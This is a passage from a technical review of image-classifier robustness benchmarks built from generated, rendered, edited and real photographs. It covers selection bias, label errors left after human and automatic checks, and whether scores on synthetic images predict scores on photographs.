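People checked the labels in ImageNet-D, but ImageNet (Failure) consists of ordinary images that four models all get wrong, and some of those probably have doubtful labels. That would make the scores on ImageNet (Failure) too low, so the comparison can't prove that the nuisances are harmless. But a large drop on ImageNet-D is not evidence that they are harmful, because the same selection produces an even larger drop on images without them.

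Other filtered photographs give similar results. The AFLite method trains many simple classifiers on a stronger model's internal description of each image, then discards the images that most of them classify correctly. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to the ImageNet validation set, and the strongest model's accuracy fell by nearly 21 points.

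### Do shared failures answer the objection?

Zhang and colleagues defend their selection of images by pointing out that the failures carry over to models not used to make it. They used between one and eight surrogate models to select images, then tested CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on them. All three became less accurate as the number of surrogates rose, although the decline slowed after four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-D exposes failures that vision models share.

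Earlier work on real photographs supports this. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, then filtered them as follows:

1. Two ResNet-50 classifiers looked at ten different crops of each picture. If either classifier got any crop right, the picture was out.
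2. A picture was also out if either classifier gave the correct category a probability above 15%.
3. To keep the mistakes varied, each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, could appear at most 15 times.
4. The researchers chose clear pictures from the remaining ones by hand.

Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures considered for ImageNet-A, 8,925 remained after filtering with classifiers, 1,452 were shortlisted for variety, and 80 entered the benchmark. DenseNet-121, which was not used for filtering, scores about 2% on ImageNet-A, as does a newly trained ResNet-50. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs from the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, so most of the pictures are recognisable.

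These results rule out the explanation that the selected pictures are hard only because of quirks in the surrogate models. But failures can transfer to unseen models for reasons unrelated to the background or material. A small, dark or partly hidden object is hard for most models to recognize against any background. Failures on ImageNet-A also transfer, although that dataset doesn't deliberately vary any such factor. The results on unseen models therefore support the claim that ImageNet-D is hard, but they don't show that its backgrounds and materials are the reason.

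The unseen models in the ImageNet-D test were not fully independent of the surrogates. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a smaller relative of the surrogates, and LLaVA processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, which is one of them. MiniGPT-4 uses a different image network, so its accuracy drop is better evidence that failures carry over to other models.

Selection also distorts measured progress over time. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models on ImageNet-A and on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that point scores rose steeply. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee". It lies at ResNet-50 because ResNet-50 was used to select the pictures. A filter based on a stronger model would probably have moved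 the knee, making a given improvement look smaller or larger.

The ImageNet-D results for the 17 classifiers trained only on ImageNet resemble the flat part of that curve. Their accuracy ranges from 57% to 72% on ordinary photographs, but only from 7% to 14% on ImageNet-D.

### Why selection penalises similar models

Selecting hard images lowers scores most for models that resemble the surrogates. In the invented example above, the fifth model made its mistakes independently and scored 40% on the selected pictures. Suppose a sixth model is as accurate as the others on the full collection, but gives the same answer as one of the surrogates on a random half of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. On the selected pictures, it gets the shared half wrong, because the surrogate did, and 40% of the rest right, so it scores 20%. The benchmark would rank it far below the fifth model,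 although the two are equally good.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a related result about test sets that keep questions few models can answer. Counting a model's own result in the selection can never raise its score on the questions that remain. Suppose a panel of eight models keeps every question that fewer than four of them solve. A model's result changes whether a question is kept only if exactly three of the other seven solve it. If the model also solves it, the question is removed and the model loses a correct answer. If the model fails, the question stays and counts as a wrong answer.

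Li measured this penalty with stored results from language and programming benchmarks. On a set of programming tasks, taking part in the selection lowered a model's score by 4.07 points with a panel of eight and by 0.39 points with a panel of 96. Related models that had not voted also scored slightly lower. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

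ImageNet-D's selection rule is much stricter than the one in Li's tests. It keeps an image only if all four surrogate models misclassify it, and three of the four are versions of CLIP. Li's figures therefore can't be applied directly, but the small number of surrogates and their similarity both suggest a larger penalty for models related to CLIP.

Experiments with language models suggest that the penalty can be large enough to change rankings. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to four language test sets, using each of 18 models as the filter, and ranked all 18 models on each filtered set. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The researchers had trained the filtering and evaluated versions separately for the task, so shared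 pretraining was enough to cause the drop.

The rest of the ranking was unstable too. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores that close together can change order by chance, so Phang and colleagues do not attribute all of the reshuffling to bias. They also found that stronger filters kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may be right.

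In the ImageNet-D results, CLIP's other advantages outweigh any such penalty. CLIP ViT-B/16 still beats the best classifier trained only on ImageNet by 7.5 points, though its lead might have been larger without the selection. Zhang and colleagues report 10.2% accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-50. As a surrogate it should have scored zero, so they probably tested another trained version of the network, or the same one under different settings.

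A random sample of the full collection would avoid both the artificial drop and the penalty. Researchers could compare every model's accuracy on "a backpack" and "a backpack in the wheat field", then publish the hard pictures separately as examples of failures. The drops would be much smaller, and might be negative for some models, but they would measure the effect of unusual scenes in general.

### Rendering scenes from 3D models

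Computer graphics offer much tighter control than a text prompt. Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, built several sets of test images with the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. They bought or downloaded 3D models of objects and surroundings. A short script sets the object, background, size, surface texture, camera angle and lighting, and the engine draws the scene. To test the background, the script changes only that setting, so the plate in the grass is the same plate, with the same food on it, as the one on the table.

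The PUG: Animals dataset contains 215,040 images, one for each combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum in otherwise identical images, the background must have caused the mistake. Photographs rarely allow this conclusion. Bordes and colleagues point out that every picture in NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, has a different background, so it is unclear whether the object or the setting caused a mistake.

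The same control works for training. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the animals in front of 50 backgrounds. It reached more than 99% accuracy on those backgrounds but 80% on the other 14. The animals, sizes, textures and camera angles were the same in both sets, so the unfamiliar backgrounds caused the drop in accuracy.

PUG: ImageNet is meant for classifiers that have already learned ImageNet's categories. It contains 88,328 images made from 724 3D models in 151 categories and varies one factor at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 11 classifiers in the 2023 results. "Turned" means rotated left or right, and "tilted" means rolled onto one side.

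| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object turned | Object tilted | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| ViT-B, larger training set | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

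Comparisons between rendered pictures are the most informative. All 11 models did much worse on tilted objects than on turned ones, and the rendered look can't explain this because the objects are the same. Comparisons with photographs are harder to interpret. ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on photographs and 29.5% on rendered pictures with varied backgrounds, but part of that 52-point difference must come from the rendered look or from unusual 3D models. The table can't show how much comes from the backgrounds, because each score is an average over all settings of one factor and there is no score for a default picture with nothing changed. For example, models would probably misclassify an empty rendered plate on every background, as they did Stable Diffusion's empty plate.

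The columns can't be used to rank the factors either. Changes in lighting produced the lowest scores for every model, but those scores depend on how dark or bright Bordes and colleagues made the scenes.

Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and robustness on PUG: ImageNet. For example, the ViT-B in the table is slightly more accurate than Swin on photographs but worse on every factor. But with only 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be significant. The published scores for backgrounds give a correlation of about 0.44, so a moderate relationship may well exist.

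Control is most useful when a task has several steps. PUG: SPAR, a set for vision-language models, first tests whether a model recognises the background, then a single animal, then the animal's position, and finally two animals together. If a model can't say which side of the picture an animal is on, the earlier steps show whether it recognised the animal at all. Most of the ten models tested recognised the backgrounds, but all ten scored between 46.7% and 52.0% when choosing between "left" and "right" for a single animal, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

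Rendering an image takes only about a second on one V100 graphics processor, compared with about three seconds for each picture in CNS-Bench. The 3D models are the main obstacle, because every category needs its own. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with an average of fewer than five models each, so one badly chosen model can affect a category's score. Vendrow and colleagues, by contrast, used textual inversion to obtain a word for each of the 1,000 categories.

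Rendered images can also lack realism. Bordes and colleagues chose the Unreal Engine because earlier rendered test sets looked artificial, and they present their images as a clear improvement. But Dünkel and colleagues note that snow is very hard to model with traditional graphics, and PUG: ImageNet doesn't vary the weather. It is better suited to testing angle, size and background, where a script can change one number without altering the rest of the scene.

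## Does a generated image still show the object in its label?

A generated image gets its label from its prompt, whereas an ImageNet photograph altered by a filter or a depth-based corruption keeps the label given by people who looked at the photograph. An image that Stable Diffusion generates from the prompt "a plunger in the badminton court" is always labeled "plunger" in the test set. If the image contains no plunger, it is out-of-class, and a classifier that correctly identifies what it shows is marked wrong.

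Images that don't show the object in their label may be rare in a generator's output but common in a finished benchmark, because selecting the images that models get wrong also selects the ones with wrong labels. Benchmark makers remove these mislabeled images with human checks and automatic filters. The filters also tend to discard valid but unusual images, which makes models look more robust than they are.

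### How the prompt and the picture come apart

The generator may leave out the labelled object. Zhang and colleagues show an image of a plunger on a badminton court that CLIP mislabelled "tennis racket". That answer would have been correct if the generator had drawn a racket instead of the plunger.

An object can also become unrecognisable. In CNS-Bench, a high setting on the snow slider may distort the object as well as add snow. Dünkel and colleagues' instructions to annotators include examples of a generated saxophone that is not recognisable as one and a hammerhead shark with none of the animal's features. A ladybird without black spots counts as a borderline case.

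Some generated images show the right kind of object but the wrong variety. Vendrow and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion may draw a different type of wolf from the one in ImageNet. This matters because many ImageNet categories are narrow. The 100 categories in CNS-Bench include 15 dog breeds, among them the whippet and the Italian greyhound, which differ mainly in size. A person who doesn't know dogs could easily approve an image of the wrong breed.

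An image may also fit two labels. If the generator adds a swimmer to a picture of a bench in a swimming pool, "swimming trunks" is a reasonable answer. This problem is larger for the cartoons in CNS-Bench, since classifiers may call a cartoon husky a "comic book". That is not one of the benchmark's 100 categories, but Dünkel and colleagues let classifiers choose from all 1,000 in ImageNet. Rescoring the cartoons with only the 100 categories as possible answers would show how much of the sudden fall in accuracy comes from "comic book". Asking people whether the picture shows a husky would not reveal this, because they will say yes.

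### How selection multiplies bad labels

ImageNet-D keeps only images that several models get wrong. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and 200 of them (2%) lack the labelled object. If the models get all 200 wrong, along with 4% of the 9,800 valid images (392), the selected set contains 592 images, and 34% of them are mislabelled.

If people then remove 95% of the bad images, 10 remain among 402, or about 2.5%. In general, let m be the share of images that lack the object, e the share of valid images that the models get wrong, and r the share of bad images that people catch. The share of bad labels in the finished set is

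m(1 − r) ÷ [m(1 − r) + e(1 − m)]

Better models increase the mislabelled share of the selected set, because fewer valid images are selected. If the models fail on only 1% of the valid images, 67% of the selected set is mislabelled before the human check and 9% after it.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the four surrogate models, misclassified just 4.2% of the generated images with unusual backgrounds. An image had to fool all four models to be selected, so at most about 420 in every 10,000 could qualify. If we assume that 200 of those 420 lacked the labelled object, nearly half of the candidates had wrong labels. A human check that caught 95% of these would still leave wrong labels on about 4% of the remaining images. So even if few generated images lack their object, the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the human check.

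*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the same effect in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, two existing benchmarks of images that are hard for classifiers. Half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so the paper could compare their labels with existing annotations. Of 5,464 such images, 32% had no correct label. ImageNet-Hard's creators had estimated 14.7% from their own inspection, but the two figures are not directly comparable. One annotator also judged 143 images from the benchmark's other sources and found wrong labels on 41%. Weighted by source size, the estimate for the whole benchmark is 36%.

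The share of bad labels was 33.5% among unchanged ImageNet photographs and 28.1% among corrupted copies. The second figure is probably lower because blur and noise make classifiers fail on some correctly labelled photographs, which adds correct labels to the set. These rates show that a benchmark of model failures can keep a large share of wrong labels even after its makers have looked for them. The rates do not apply to ImageNet-D, where the errors come from a generator and people checked the images after selection.

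### The human check for ImageNet-D

Graduate students checked the selected ImageNet-D images first, though Zhang and colleagues do not say how many they removed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then answered two questions about each image:

- Can you recognise the named object, allowing for a rare background, texture, material or style?
- Could the object in the image be used as the named object?

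A yes to either question was enough. Each task had up to 20 images and included a clear example of the object, a picture of something else, and repeated pictures to test consistency. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed these tests. Ten workers judged each image, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks. Agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D images was 91.09%.

The question about use makes sense for a benchmark that varies materials, because a chair made of glass is still a chair. But it also allows labels that most people wouldn't choose. A wooden crate could serve as a bench, so a classifier that answered "crate", another ImageNet category, would be marked wrong even though most people would agree with it.

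Both questions also name the object, which makes it easier to see what the generator was supposed to draw. The picture of something else is an easy test, such as a ladle when the worker is looking for a chair in Zhang and colleagues' example. It catches careless workers but not those who would accept a picture that almost matches the label. Neither question covers whether the picture shows a second object with its own ImageNet category. Zhang and colleagues wanted every image to show a single category, but only the students' check could have ensured that.

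The paper does not define agreement, so 91.09% may not be the share of valid images. If it is, and models failed on all the invalid ones, removing those images would raise ResNet-101's accuracy only from 12.6% to 13.9%, but MiniGPT-4's from 72.0% to 79.0%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy would then be 9.8 points lower than on ImageNet photographs, instead of 16.8. Bad labels therefore matter more for the conclusion that ImageNet-D is hard for vision-language models than for the very low scores of older classifiers.

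### The human checks for edited photographs

LANCE's caption edits may accidentally remove the labelled object, and its text filter is meant to catch the edits that do. Prabhu and colleagues tested the filter on 500 hand-judged captions, and it caught 98.4% of the edits it should have removed. It missed one that changed a typewriter to a painting in a photograph labelled "space bar". In another failure, a typewriter became a stapler, which also has no space bar.

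Fifteen people then judged 50 edited images, ten for each type of edit. They considered the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. The figure was 99% for changed adjectives, 97% for subjects, 94% for objects, and 93% for both backgrounds and domains (such as turning a photograph into a painting).

An error rate of 5% sounds low, but LANCE's accuracy drops are small too. If a share w of the edited images is out of class, and a classifier never gives the expected label for those, then

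measured drop = (1 − w) × drop on valid images + w × accuracy on original images

With w = 5%, the last term is 4.0 points for ResNet-50, whose measured drop is 5.8 points. For ConvNeXt, the term is 4.3 points and the measured drop is 4.2. Bad labels could therefore explain most of ResNet-50's drop and all of ConvNeXt's.

This is close to a worst case. People may have doubted some labels that were correct, and a classifier may still label an image of a desk "space bar". Fifty images are also too few for a precise estimate. Asking the same people about the unedited photographs would have shown how often they reject a correct label, which is needed to interpret the 95%.

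People can also accept a label even though the object has changed enough to mislead a classifier. Malik and colleagues found that LANCE's edits lowered accuracy even with the backgrounds masked out, so a plausible label is not evidence that the object stayed the same.

Malik and colleagues' method, ObjectCompose, keeps the photographed object and generates only its surroundings. The object is therefore unlikely to be missing, but the generator may add another object or extend the original one beyond its outline. Malik and colleagues saw such extensions on small objects, so they chose photographs with large objects and slightly widened the outlines.

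To look for unwanted objects, Malik and colleagues used EVA-CLIP, one of the models they were testing. Its largest version labelled 95.84% of the original photographs correctly and 88.33% of the versions with coloured backgrounds. When they added the new background to the caption, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy on the edited pictures rose to 92.95%. They conclude that extra objects did not cause the drop in accuracy. They also examined pictures that the model still got wrong and attributed most of these errors to complex background patterns.

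The caption test is weak evidence. If they added the background only to the correct category's caption, the background alone would make that caption match the picture better. They also describe the remaining difference of 2.89 points as the share of misclassified pictures, but an accuracy of 92.95% means about 7% were misclassified, or nearly 390 of the 5,505.

A separate experiment in the paper better indicates where the generator may have added objects. FastSAM, the program that outlined each object before the edit, outlined it again afterwards. The table shows how often the two outlines were nearly the same (an intersection over union above 0.8) or almost completely different (below 0.2).

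| Background prompt | Outlines nearly the same (%) | Outlines almost completely different (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Names only the object | 64.9 | 8.1 |
| Caption of the original scene | 69.6 | 5.7 |
| Colour | 89.7 | 1.7 |
| Texture | 91.0 | 2.1 |

Malik and colleagues present these results as a test of FastSAM. FastSAM sometimes picks the wrong area, but it did this far more often when the prompt named the object. One plausible reason is that "a picture of a goldfinch" led the generator to draw a second goldfinch. The label would still be correct, but the picture would be easier to classify, which could also help explain why CLIP did better on these edits than on the original photographs.

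### What the automatic filters remove

Human checks are impractical for hundreds of thousands of images, so ImageNet* and CNS-Bench rely mainly on filters. For ImageNet*, Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to score how well each image matches a caption containing the category name. They set the threshold for each category at the 20th percentile of the scores for its real validation photographs, so a fifth of those photographs would fail. They use a second threshold, set by looking at a few images, to test whether the intended change is visible.

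| Picture | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 92.6 |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9 |
| In the grass | 80.3 |
| In the snow | 73.2 |
| In the rain | 48.3 |
| Embroidery | 33.0 |
| With a person | 29.9 |

Plain generated pictures pass more often than real photographs, at 92.6% against 80%. They match CLIP's representation of the category more closely than the photographs they are supposed to imitate do. The low figures further down reflect more than missing objects, because a clear picture of a backpack also fails if the generator left out the rain.

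Vendrow and colleagues tested the filter with paid workers, who saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given object or change. Five workers judged each grid, and an image's selection frequency was the fraction of them who picked it. Filtering consistently raised this frequency for both objects and changes. The filter therefore removes many bad images, but selection frequency doesn't measure how many good ones it also removes.

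Dünkel and colleagues measured both effects. They generated 24,000 images of 100 categories, in series with increasing snow or an increasingly strong cartoon style, then discarded every series whose unaltered image was already doubtful. Most of the remaining images passed an automatic check. To pass, an image had to be classified correctly by DINOv2 (an image model trained without captions or labels) and by at least one of three ordinary classifiers, and its CLIP score for matching the caption had to be high enough. Two annotators judged each of the 2,737 images that did not pass.

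| Slider scale | Images left for people to judge | Judged clearly valid | Valid share of all 2,966 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 26 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 153 | 93 | 98.0 |
| 1.5 | 487 | 261 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 823 | 355 | 84.2 |
| 2.5 | 1,237 | 381 | 71.1 |

In some of the remaining images the object is still partly recognisable, and in others it is completely lost. The number of these images rises steeply as the nuisance gets stronger. Without a filter, a classifier's accuracy would fall as the snow gets heavier, even if the snow itself had no effect on the classifier.

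The annotations allowed Dünkel and colleagues to compare a filter based on CLIP captions with their own, which makes four measurements:

- how well the picture fits the category name, according to CLIP
- how well it fits the category name plus the nuisance, according to CLIP
- how similar it is to its own unaltered version, according to CLIP
- how similar it is to its own unaltered version, according to DINOv2

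The four-part filter removes an image if at least two of these are too low.

| Filter | Out-of-class images removed (%) | Valid images removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 90 | 36 |
| Four-part | 88 | 12 |

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 images don't show the object in their label. The CLIP filter keeps 4 of these and 614 valid images, while the four-part filter keeps 5 and 845. With either filter, fewer than 1% of the remaining labels are wrong, but the CLIP filter discards 231 more valid images.

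The filters discard mostly pictures that are hard to recognise, and this raises every model's score. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 95% of 640 typical pictures and 70% of 360 unusual ones, or 86% overall. Its accuracy rises to 95% if a filter removes all the unusual pictures, and to about 88% if the filter removes only 120 of them. Dünkel and colleagues saw this effect with a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell less on images from the CLIP filter than on images that people had approved. With the four-part filter, the drop was close to the drop on the human-approved images.

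They also score models only on series in which the picture is valid at every strength. If heavy snow hides a husky, the pictures of that husky in light snow are dropped too. This keeps the comparison between strengths fair, but it favours objects that stay visible at the highest strength.

As a final check, seven people looked at 300 random images from the finished benchmark, with two people judging each image. They found three that were out of class, or 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The rate may be higher at the strongest setting, scale 2.5. The sample contains about 50 images at each of the six scales, so if all three out-of-class images were at scale 2.5, the rate there would be 6%. Bad labels could then account for all of CLIP ViT-L/14's 5-point drop at that scale, but less than half of ResNet-50's 18-point drop.

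### Filtering with the models under test

When CLIP is tested on images it has filtered, the filter has already removed many that CLIP would likely misclassify. This is because filtering and classification both depend on CLIP's score for how well an image matches its label. The filter compares that score with a fixed threshold, while classification compares it with the scores for the captions of all the other categories.

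ImageNet-D has the opposite bias, because its selection rule penalises models related to CLIP. A comparison between CLIP and an ordinary classifier could therefore give different results on the two benchmarks just because of how their makers chose the images.

CNS-Bench may favour CLIP ViT-B/16, which Dünkel and colleagues used to screen captions when they built their annotated set. On the finished benchmark, ViT-B/16 has a relative error of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.591 for the similar ViT-B/32. It also does about as well as the much larger ViT-L/14 (0.228) and better than that model's high-resolution version (0.274). If the final filter also used ViT-B/16, it may have selected images that suit this model. But ViT-B/16 processes images in finer detail than ViT-B/32, so it may just be the better model.

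The evaluation of the four-part filter is also partly circular, because DINOv2 supplies one of the filter's four measurements and helped determine which images counted as valid without a human check. The filter's decisions will tend to match these labels, so it may actually remove more than 12% of valid images. The annotated set covers only two of the benchmark's 14 changes, snow and cartoons.

Dünkel and colleagues deliberately kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter, which avoids biasing the comparison among ordinary classifiers. To test for bias in the comparison with CLIP and DINOv2, they could filter the same 420,000 images with models unrelated to those two and check whether the ranking changes.

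### When a real object disappears in the fog

Depth-based corruption alters a photograph of a real object, so it can't change the object's class, for example from whippet to greyhound, but it can hide the object. With fog from 3D Common Corruptions at a density of 0.1 per metre, a bench 40 metres away keeps less than 2% of its contrast, too little for a person to see. The label is still true of the scene, but the image no longer shows the bench. Pixel corruptions can also hide small objects.

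Images in which fog or occlusion hides the object are easier to find than a generator's mistakes. The program can calculate how much contrast the fog removes at each distance and what share of the object is occluded. A benchmark maker can set a limit and discard every image beyond it without using CLIP, though the limit is only as reliable as the depth map.

Labelling errors in the original dataset affect the measured accuracy drop less than a generator's errors do. A mislabelled ImageNet photograph has the wrong label both before and after fog is added, so it has little effect on the drop. A generator's errors become more common as the nuisance gets stronger, so they add to the drop.

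### An audit of the generated sets

The human checks of these generated and edited images all come from the teams that made them, and each team asked different questions. An independent audit could use the same procedure for every benchmark:

1. Draw images at random from every nuisance and severity, and mix in ordinary ImageNet photographs as a control.
2. Ask people what each picture shows before they see any label.
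3. Show them the official label among several alternatives, including the models' most common wrong answers, and let them choose every one that fits. Specialists should judge the dog breeds.
4. Do the same for a sample of the images that the filters rejected.
5. Score the models again on the valid images, accepting every label that people accepted.

The rejected images would show how many difficult but valid pictures the filters removed, and the new scores would show whether bad labels affect the drops or the rankings. About 1,800 images are enough to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. ImageNet-D is small enough to check completely, since five opinions on each of its 4,835 images would take about 24,000 judgements. Language or vision models could not replace the human judges, because *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that model judges miss many wrong labels and that their error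 rates vary with the kind of image.

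## Do results on synthetic images predict results on photographs?

People who choose a classifier from its synthetic benchmark scores will mostly use it on photographs. They may want to know which scenes it will fail on, how much accuracy it will lose, or which of several models will do best. A benchmark can predict one of these well and the others badly. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats ranking the models correctly as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test, even if its scores are too high or too low.

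For pixel corruptions, the main evidence is a correlation of 0.76 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between results on filtered street photographs and results in real bad weather. Tests of depth-based corruptions and generated images have been smaller and less direct.

### Test sets made only of photographs

One response is to test only on photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app showed each worker which object to fetch, which of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app picked these settings at random, so a chair might end up on its back in a bathroom. Six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, across the 113 categories the two share.

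Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, searched the web for unusual pictures of ten kinds of object, using phrases such as "car+hotdog", and kept 2,632.

ObjectNet was not very expensive, although cost is the usual objection to such collections. A photograph took about a minute and a half and workers earned about $10 an hour, so the wages for all 95,824 photographs come to roughly $24,000. Barbu and colleagues then discarded about half of them, often because a worker had photographed a picture of the object on a screen. OOD-CV took 15 minutes per image, more than 650 hours in total, but the annotators also marked each object's position in three dimensions, which a test of classifiers doesn't need.

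Photographic benchmarks are more seriously limited by what people can find or stage. ObjectNet contains only movable indoor objects, so it has no huskies or fog. Zhao and colleagues left out bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual photographs of them.

It is also hard to tell what causes a mistake. An ObjectNet photograph may combine an unusual room, rotation and camera angle, and its lighting and camera also differ from ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues report gaps of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. However, they ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each category before averaging, which produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference. A category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a classifier's true accuracy were 30% in every room, its best and worst rooms would still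 differ by about 15 points on average by chance.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cropped ObjectNet photographs to the object to test the influence of the surroundings. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points overall, and from 27% to 70% on bananas in one test. Cropping also makes the object larger, so removing the background may not account for the whole gain.

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing photographs with more than one nuisance. Their ResNet-50 labelled 85.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, 78.7% of those with unusual backgrounds and 69.2% of those with bad weather. They also found that an unusual pose alone lowered accuracy by 11.4 points and bad weather alone by 16.0, but the two together lowered it by 35.4, 8 points more than their sum. Real scenes often combine nuisances, so a benchmark that changes one thing at a time may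 underestimate how much accuracy a model loses in use, however realistic its images are.

Barbu and colleagues do not argue for photographs alone. They conclude that developers need both real and simulated data, with and without controls.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes with real objects

The most direct way to test whether a classifier's failure on a synthetic image also occurs on a photograph is to build the scene and photograph it. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this for rendered images in *3DB*. Their program, also called 3DB, places 3D models of objects in a virtual scene, varies settings such as pose and camera position, and records when a classifier fails.

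The researchers obtained 3D models of a real studio room and of objects they could put in it. For each object, they chose five renderings that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly and five that it got wrong. They used a phone app to arrange the real object in the room to match each rendering, and took a photograph. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time.

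Half the renderings were failures by design, so results on the photographs would have matched 50% of the time if the two were unrelated. The actual match of 85% is well above chance, and it was measured scene by scene, which is a stricter test than comparing averages. Bowls, mugs and sandals gave more reliable results than metal objects such as hammers and drills, whose reflections are harder to simulate. Small differences in placement may explain some of the 15% that did not match. Photographing each scene twice, with the object removed and put back in between, would show how often results on two real photographs disagree.

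The experiment covers one classifier in one room, and the researchers had adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand to look more realistic. It also doesn't measure failure rates, because the researchers fixed the number of failures in advance. Other results in the paper suggest that accuracy on rendered images is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. On a plain white background, the ResNet-18 recognised a rendered lemon every time, compared with 76% of ImageNet's lemons, but a rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% of ImageNet's bowls.

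The closest equivalent for images generated from text prompts comes from Vendrow and colleagues, who photographed one real object, a plate, with and without food.

### Depth-based blur and After Effects

Depth-based corruptions have had no such test. In the closest comparison, Kar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between one model's errors on their refocused images and its errors on versions made with Adobe After Effects. The correlation was clearly lower for two ImageNet-C filters, uniform defocus and shot noise. These filters are a useful control because some scenes, such as cluttered rooms, are hard to interpret under any distortion. If that explained the 0.80, the filters should have shown a similar correlation.

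But After Effects also simulates blur, and the 200 test scenes are computer-generated, so the comparison doesn't involve a camera. If both programs handle the edges of objects unrealistically, their results could agree closely and still differ from a photograph. Kar and colleagues call the comparison a proxy and explain that labelled photographs with real blur are scarce. They tried their models on photographs from a good camera, but show only example predictions, without scores.

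The comparison included only one model, which estimated surface normals. That task depends on fine shading and edges, which blur destroys. A classifier may still recognise a blurred bench from its outline, so the correlation for classifiers could be higher or lower.

Real blur is one of the easier effects to photograph. A photographer can put a camera on a tripod and shoot the same scene twice, once with a narrow aperture, which keeps nearly everything in focus, and once with a wide one, which blurs whatever is nearer or farther than the subject. The object and its label stay the same. Researchers could then apply the depth-based blur to the sharp photograph and see whether classifiers make the same mistakes on the result as on the photograph with real blur.

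### Generated weather and OOD-CV

Dünkel and colleagues compared CNS-Bench's generated weather with real weather in OOD-CV. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs. They then made snow, rain and fog sliders for the dataset's ten categories and generated images at slider scales from 0 to 3. OOD-CV labels its weather photographs only as "weather", so they used CLIP to sort them by weather type.

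| Weather in OOD-CV | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |
| All | 500 | 68.4 |

Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5. It began to fall at scale 2, with the largest drop in fog, but always remained higher than accuracy on OOD-CV.

The flat stretch up to a scale of 1.5 is expected, because people could clearly identify the change in only about half of CNS-Bench's images at that scale. Fog had the lowest accuracy in both sets, but this is weak evidence that they agree. The OOD-CV figure is based on 24 photographs and has a 95% range of about 43% to 79%, so fog may not be the hardest weather in that set.

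Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower OOD-CV scores to other nuisances in the photographs, such as partly hidden objects and small or noisy images. Zhao and colleagues, however, say they kept photographs that differed mainly in one nuisance. Adam Kortylewski is an author of both papers.

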